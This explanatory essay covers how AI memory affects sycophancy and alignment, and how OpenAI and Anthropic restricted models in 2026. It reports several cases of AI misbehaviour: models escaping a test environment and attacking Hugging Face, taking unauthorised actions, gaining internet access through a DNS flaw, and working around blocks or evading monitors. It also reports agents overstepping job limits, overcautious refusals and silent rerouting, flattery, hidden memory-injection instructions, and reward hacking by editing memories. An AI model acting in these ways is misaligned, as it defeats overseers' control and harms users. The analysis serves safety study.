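For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten questions about everyday conflicts, based on posts in a Reddit forum. The forum's members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as flattering if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

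Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Flattering answers, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
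| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three models, the short profile increased flattery much more than the full history did, although it contained less information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the user raised flattery by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that a developer may be able to avoid the problem without removing memory. But the researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so they had to build their own profiles.

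*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, giving them about ten invented memories with each question. In 200 cases, the memories included a belief or trait of the user that should not have affected the answer, and the median model failed 97.8 per cent of the time. In another 200, they included details from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median model failed 53 per cent of the time.

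Those figures exaggerate how often ordinary users would see a bad answer. The researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If each answer to a question about unrelated details had a 22 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in three would be

$$1-(1-0.22)^3 \approx 53\%.$$

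The true rate for single answers could be between 22 and 53 per cent, depending on how much the cases differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, the rate for stored beliefs is at least 72 per cent. Models also flattered users less when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories caused part of the effect.

The evidence on persuasion is less direct. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) describes an experiment on Reddit in which AI messages tailored to their readers were up to six times as persuasive as messages written by people. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal information from the effect of using AI. The researchers also decided not to publish after Reddit users objected to being studied without their knowledge. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of debates, which found that people were more likely to come to agree with a model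 that had their personal information.

Neither experiment used a chatbot's memory. Ireri expects memory to have a stronger effect because it can hold much more than a few demographic details or old posts. She adds that even close friends rarely know someone across a whole lifetime, which limits each friend's influence. An assistant that remembered everything might not have that limit.

### How memory could change a system after testing

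Herd expects developers to add useful memory because a system that can't learn on the job is worth less to employers. He argues that the same memory can change a system's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers and users want.

New beliefs can change how a system behaves even if its stated goals stay the same. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion to memory. It would then apply its training differently in every later task. A developer would like to block such beliefs, but they are difficult to separate from the ones that make memory useful.

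Herd's evidence that this already happens is anecdotal. He mentions conversations in which ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He says ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed, but that he hasn't examined the reports closely. As a better test, he proposes giving existing models a memory in a simulated text world and recording how their beliefs change. This wouldn't require a very capable system, so developers could run it now.

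DeChant's more general concern is about episodic memory, a system's memory of particular events it took part in. Nobody can know before release what a system will experience, so nobody can test it with the memories it will later have. Even if a system has only 100 notes and retrieves five for each task, there are about 75 million possible sets. Most would not affect safety, but testers can't easily tell which ones would. DeChant points to research in which several hundred examples in a prompt overrode a model's safety training, and suggests that a set of retrieved memories could do the same by accident.

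Memory could also help a system that was already trying to deceive people. The system could keep track of what it had done and what it had told its supervisors, or learn when safety checks usually happen. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about long-term memory, because writing out its reasoning may have helped the model in ways unrelated to remembering past events.

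### How an office assistant could learn a false rule

Suppose a company requires two people to approve every invoice. One day a manager tells its AI assistant to pay an urgent invoice with only one approval, and the assistant saves the note "Invoices under £5,000 need one approval." If it handles ten invoices under £5,000 a day and nobody notices the mistake for 30 working days, it will pay 300 invoices without requiring a second approval. An assistant without memory would have made the exception only for the urgent invoice.

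An outsider could cause the same error by hiding that sentence in a document the assistant reads. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had tried something similar by putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). The instructions told chatbots to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. This finding does not show how often the instructions worked.

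DeChant proposes four principles for safer memory, and each would help with the false rule in a different way.

1. *People can read the memories.* An accountant who searches the notes for "approval" finds the false rule. If the assistant had learned it through a change to its parameters, the accountant could find it only by noticing incorrect payments.
2. *Users can add and delete memories.* The accountant deletes the rule and adds the correct one. She can also add a record of the mistake as a warning.
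3. *Memories are separate from the rest of the system.* The accountant removes all the notes and gives the same model the same invoice. If it now asks for a second approval, the notes caused the error. She can then correct them without retraining the model.
4. *The AI system can't edit its memories.* The assistant can't change the record of the 300 payments to make them look correct. DeChant's worry here is reward hacking. If a system's reward depends on its own report of its work, it may score higher by changing its memory than by working better.

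These principles would make the false rule easier to find and undo if somebody checks the assistant's memories, but they would not stop the assistant from saving it. In Dash and colleagues' study, users who had any memories had about 32 each, which a person can read in a few minutes. An office assistant might collect thousands. DeChant therefore wants systems to produce summaries of anything potentially dangerous and to answer questions about their memories, such as what was different this time.

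The third principle would rule out some continual learning methods, because they store new experience in the parameters. DeChant accepts that keeping memories separate may make systems less capable. The fourth principle conflicts with existing products, because in Dash and colleagues' study ChatGPT used a tool that could update and delete memories as well as create them. A possible compromise is to let a system add dated entries but never change old ones. The assistant could then record that a rule was wrong, and the accountant could still see the original.

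Deletion also has to work. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request but at other times could restore deleted ones.

### The case against limits

DeChant himself doesn't want systems to go without memory, because it can also make them safer. People can't watch every step of a long task, but an accurate record lets them find out afterwards what a system did and why. This argument supports keeping records, but the system needn't be able to read them. A company could save a full log for its auditors and still start the assistant each morning with no memory of earlier work. That would prevent false rules from building up, although the log would contain the same private information as a memory.

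It would also erase every correction. If the accountant explained the approval rule on Monday, she would have to explain it again on Tuesday. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this kind of loss by letting models see only the memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. As they raised the required similarity from 0 to 60 per cent, failures caused by unrelated memories fell from 50 per cent to zero, and failures caused by stored beliefs fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But models failed to make full use of *relevant* memories in 97 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent. Having a second language model choose the memories instead preserved more useful information but hardly changed flattery.

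Better models may reduce the need for such a trade-off. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use relevant memories in 2 per cent of cases and misused unrelated ones in 18 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as good at using relevant memories but misused unrelated ones in about 60 per cent. Developers can also limit where a system uses a memory instead of deleting it. Ireri favours keeping each project's memories separate, so that what someone says about an illness doesn't affect help with a spreadsheet.

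Developers have commercial reasons to avoid broader limits. An assistant with a memory of its user's work saves time and gives the user a reason to stay with its developer. Flattery may also be profitable. CJR cites a paper in *Science* in which people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. A developer that restricts memory to reduce flattery could therefore lose customers because its product is less convenient and less pleasant to use.

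### Forgetting for the system's own sake

Tkachenko (2024), in *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk*, gives a different reason to limit memory, the welfare of the AI system itself. He argues that without a reliable test for consciousness, people can't rule out that a language model has some rudimentary experience and finds its often tedious work unpleasant. Past experiences can affect a system now only through its memory, so blocking access to that memory or regularly erasing it could reduce any suffering they cause. It could also prevent the system from developing a lasting sense of self that might suffer.

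One advantage of limiting what an AI system remembers is that developers can do it without first establishing whether the system is conscious. But erasing memories wouldn't stop an unpleasant experience while it was happening, and if the system were conscious and valued its memories, erasing them might even harm it. Limiting memory conflicts less with monitoring than it seems to, since people could keep a record of the system's work that the system itself couldn't read.

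## What developers restrict today

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added many new limits on who could use their models and what the models could access. They disclosed much less about limits on what the models learn. Most of the limits they describe for personal data and conversations protect privacy and have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

European law requires developers to describe their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published to meet that requirement, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from web pages, partner companies, users' conversations, paid professionals and other AI models. Anthropic (2026) publishes shorter summaries for its Claude models. The table draws on these documents, the two companies' statements about safety, and the Social Science Research Council's account of chatbot memory in October 2025.

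| | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude 5.5 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subjects in training data | "Safety filtering", subjects not named | Filtering by "classification", purpose not stated |
| Personal information in training data | Filters reduce it | Not mentioned in the model summaries |
| Users' conversations in training data | May include ChatGPT and Codex conversations, subject to opt-outs | Feedback, bug reports and data that users have permitted (for Opus 5.5, simply "user data") |
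| Memory across sessions | Saved facts and recent conversations | Search of past conversations, automatic summaries |
| Internet and tools | No live internet in frontier training, but a browser and connected apps in products | Software blocks unexpected internet access during tests |

"Safety filtering" could mean removing recipes for nerve agents, or removing only abusive images and malware. OpenAI is clearer about privacy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on how the company filtered the training data, and the only example given is the reduction of personal information.

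### What the filters leave in the models

The models' abilities are more informative than these descriptions. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking skills as "Critical", which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic treats even Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Whatever the companies removed from the training data, the models still have these abilities. Filtering may have made them less dangerous, but outsiders can't tell because they can't compare the models with unfiltered versions.

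OpenAI used to be more specific. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the material its filters targeted. According to the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, the company reused those filters, mainly against dangerous biological knowledge. So a leading developer has filtered dangerous subjects out of the training data for released models as well as experimental ones.

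The best public evidence on data filtering at Anthropic is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that the company filters the training data for its commercial models in the same way. Jerry Wei said that narrow filters had little effect, which suggests a reason Anthropic might not rely on them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gives similar reasons for caution in its report on safeguards. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and a model may infer some of what a filter removes.

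The Forum considers the alternatives even less certain. A little retraining may be enough to reverse unlearning. Developers could use distillation to make specialised models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks information about biological weapons, but they would have to build and maintain many models. The report concludes that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", such as blocking dangerous requests, because they can put these in place and test them more reliably.

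Filtering matters more for open-weight models because their users can remove such safeguards. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out viral data. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters. That justification is weak when the missing data are public, since retraining even the largest models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cost only about $80.

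OpenAI also uses training data to influence how a model behaves. It credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data". The phrase could mean adding examples of good AI behaviour, as Tice and colleagues did, or removing examples of bad behaviour.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations that pass its checks and, through a security product, to some business customers. This arrangement would make little sense if Anthropic had removed the sensitive knowledge during training, because lifting the safeguards would then give approved scientists very little.

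The safeguards also depend on how capable a model is. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than the weaker Sonnet 5.5, which limit some biology research that could do good as well as harm. Anthropic also watches for misuse, and in September it announced that it had blocked users who may have been doing risky biological research, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports.

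Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It had flagged science questions as hacking or biology and handed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55 per cent less often than Fable 5.1 did. A developer can fix an overcautious safeguard with an update, but if it had removed too much from the training data, it would have to train the model further.

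Anthropic also restricted help with building advanced AI. At first, Fable 5 passed some of these requests to a weaker model without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). After complaints, Anthropic made the switch visible and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own AI research and let everyone else use it. His objection has some merit, because a limit on other people's AI research can protect a company's lead as well as the public.

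Some limits on who can use AI models came from the US government. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline days after launching them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of security and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI objected to making this process "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

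### Internet access after the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had also taken unauthorised actions. In one case, an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the test environment gave the model internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

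OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new controls. Stronger barriers separate untrusted programs from the internet and from the company's other networks. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems.

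In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the work. By November, the company could stop a run from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosures. Stopping a model takes seconds, but deciding to stop it may take up to an hour. A fast system can do a lot of damage in that time, which is a good reason to cut off its internet access in advance.

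Test results give another reason for restrictions. When a warning or access restriction blocked a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. The tests were deliberately difficult and left out the usual outside safeguards, so they don't measure how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use.

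The advantage of monitoring is that it can block one user and let another through. Saving computation is probably not why developers favour it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models, whereas filtering adds very little to the computation for training, as described earlier.

The new barriers soon failed. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

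That decision limits what a model can access more than what it can learn, because developers can still train models on saved web pages and copies of websites. They have to pay for those copies, so a restriction adopted for safety makes training by practice more expensive.

Access widens again when training ends. OpenAI's employees can connect a model in internal use to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledged that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

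Anthropic responded similarly but kept some tests online. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Memory and always-on agents

Memory, by contrast, has become less restricted. On 29 September, nine days after the DNS incident, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates jobs to other agents.

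OpenAI tested whether a dot would respect the limits of each job when it did many in a row. Each test consisted of a first task, several related tasks and a final one, all in the same lasting environment, and what the dot had permission to do often changed without anyone saying so. With seven tasks in total, the dot overstepped moderately in 8.6 per cent of tests, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. With twelve tasks, it did so in 19.7 per cent. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the second figure should have been about

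$$1-(1-0.086)^{12/7} \approx 14\%.$$

The higher result fits DeChant's concern that a system becomes harder to predict as its history grows. It supports that concern only weakly, because the test was small and the difference could be due to chance, and because OpenAI saw no severe violations. In a separate test, dots received 50,000 emails, of which 16,600 were malicious, and none of the attacks succeeded.

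OpenAI manages these risks by controlling what a dot may do. It instructs the system to ask the user for approval before certain actions, such as a purchase. In tests of ordinary office work, similar instructions cut harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra. Such instructions seem to help less when a model is already careful.

Ordinary chatbots also save memories without being asked, and deleting them hasn't always worked, as described earlier. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let parents switch off the memory feature for a teenager. The other rules for users under 18 mostly concern what the model says, covering sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders and romantic role play.

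Concern for safety can lead a company to keep more information about its users. OpenAI has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations, because a plan to harm oneself or others may not be clear from any single message. Retention can also deter customers. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required that data from the model's use be retained. A company that relies on detecting misuse needs records of what people ask, so stricter control of users can reduce their privacy.

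### What the law requires

The laws that apply to these companies require them to disclose and manage risks but mostly let them choose the safeguards. The European form that OpenAI completed includes a question about how a developer removes illegal content. OpenAI's answer lists keyword rules, classifiers and a method for comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. The form has no question about legal material that could help someone build a weapon, such as a virology paper.

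The form is also of little use for judging whether text is running out, because its largest category is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which Meta had already exceeded with Llama 3 in 2024.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names two further sets of rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the company to document how it manages catastrophic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a public summary of how the company deals with similar dangers. The code lists filtering training data among several possible safeguards.

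President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a system for testing advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The order describes participation as voluntary, and it addresses the timing of release without restricting what models learn. The Chinese dataset standards described earlier do require developers to exclude material, but for political reasons.

### Whether restraint is growing

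Pausing training is costly, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some of their work. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The 11-day stop followed in September. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article, reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pretraining and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

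These pauses were too short to have much effect on measured progress. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the 25 days of the two main pauses, the company would have lost about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the recent rate of 14 points a year. That is well within the index's margin of error. In fact, much of its other work continued.

Developers also kept expanding their products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens of context at the standard price per token. OpenAI was still collecting training data for GPT-6 Astra on 6 August, four weeks before its release. Axios noted in September that both companies were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping."

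More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Exame's account adds that the stronger limits under discussion include keeping future models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, which is a fair point when employees can connect such models to internal messages and code.

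*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for stricter rules and cited their own voluntary pauses. Unlike a voluntary pause, a law would also bind their competitors.

The new restrictions described here, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced during 2026, limited customers, tools, release dates or training time. None removed a subject from a model's training data. This supports the view that developers restrict users and tools more than data, at least for models they run on their own servers. The public record may exaggerate the difference, because customers notice at once when a model refuses a request or a company withdraws the model, but nobody outside the company can see which documents it left out of the training data.
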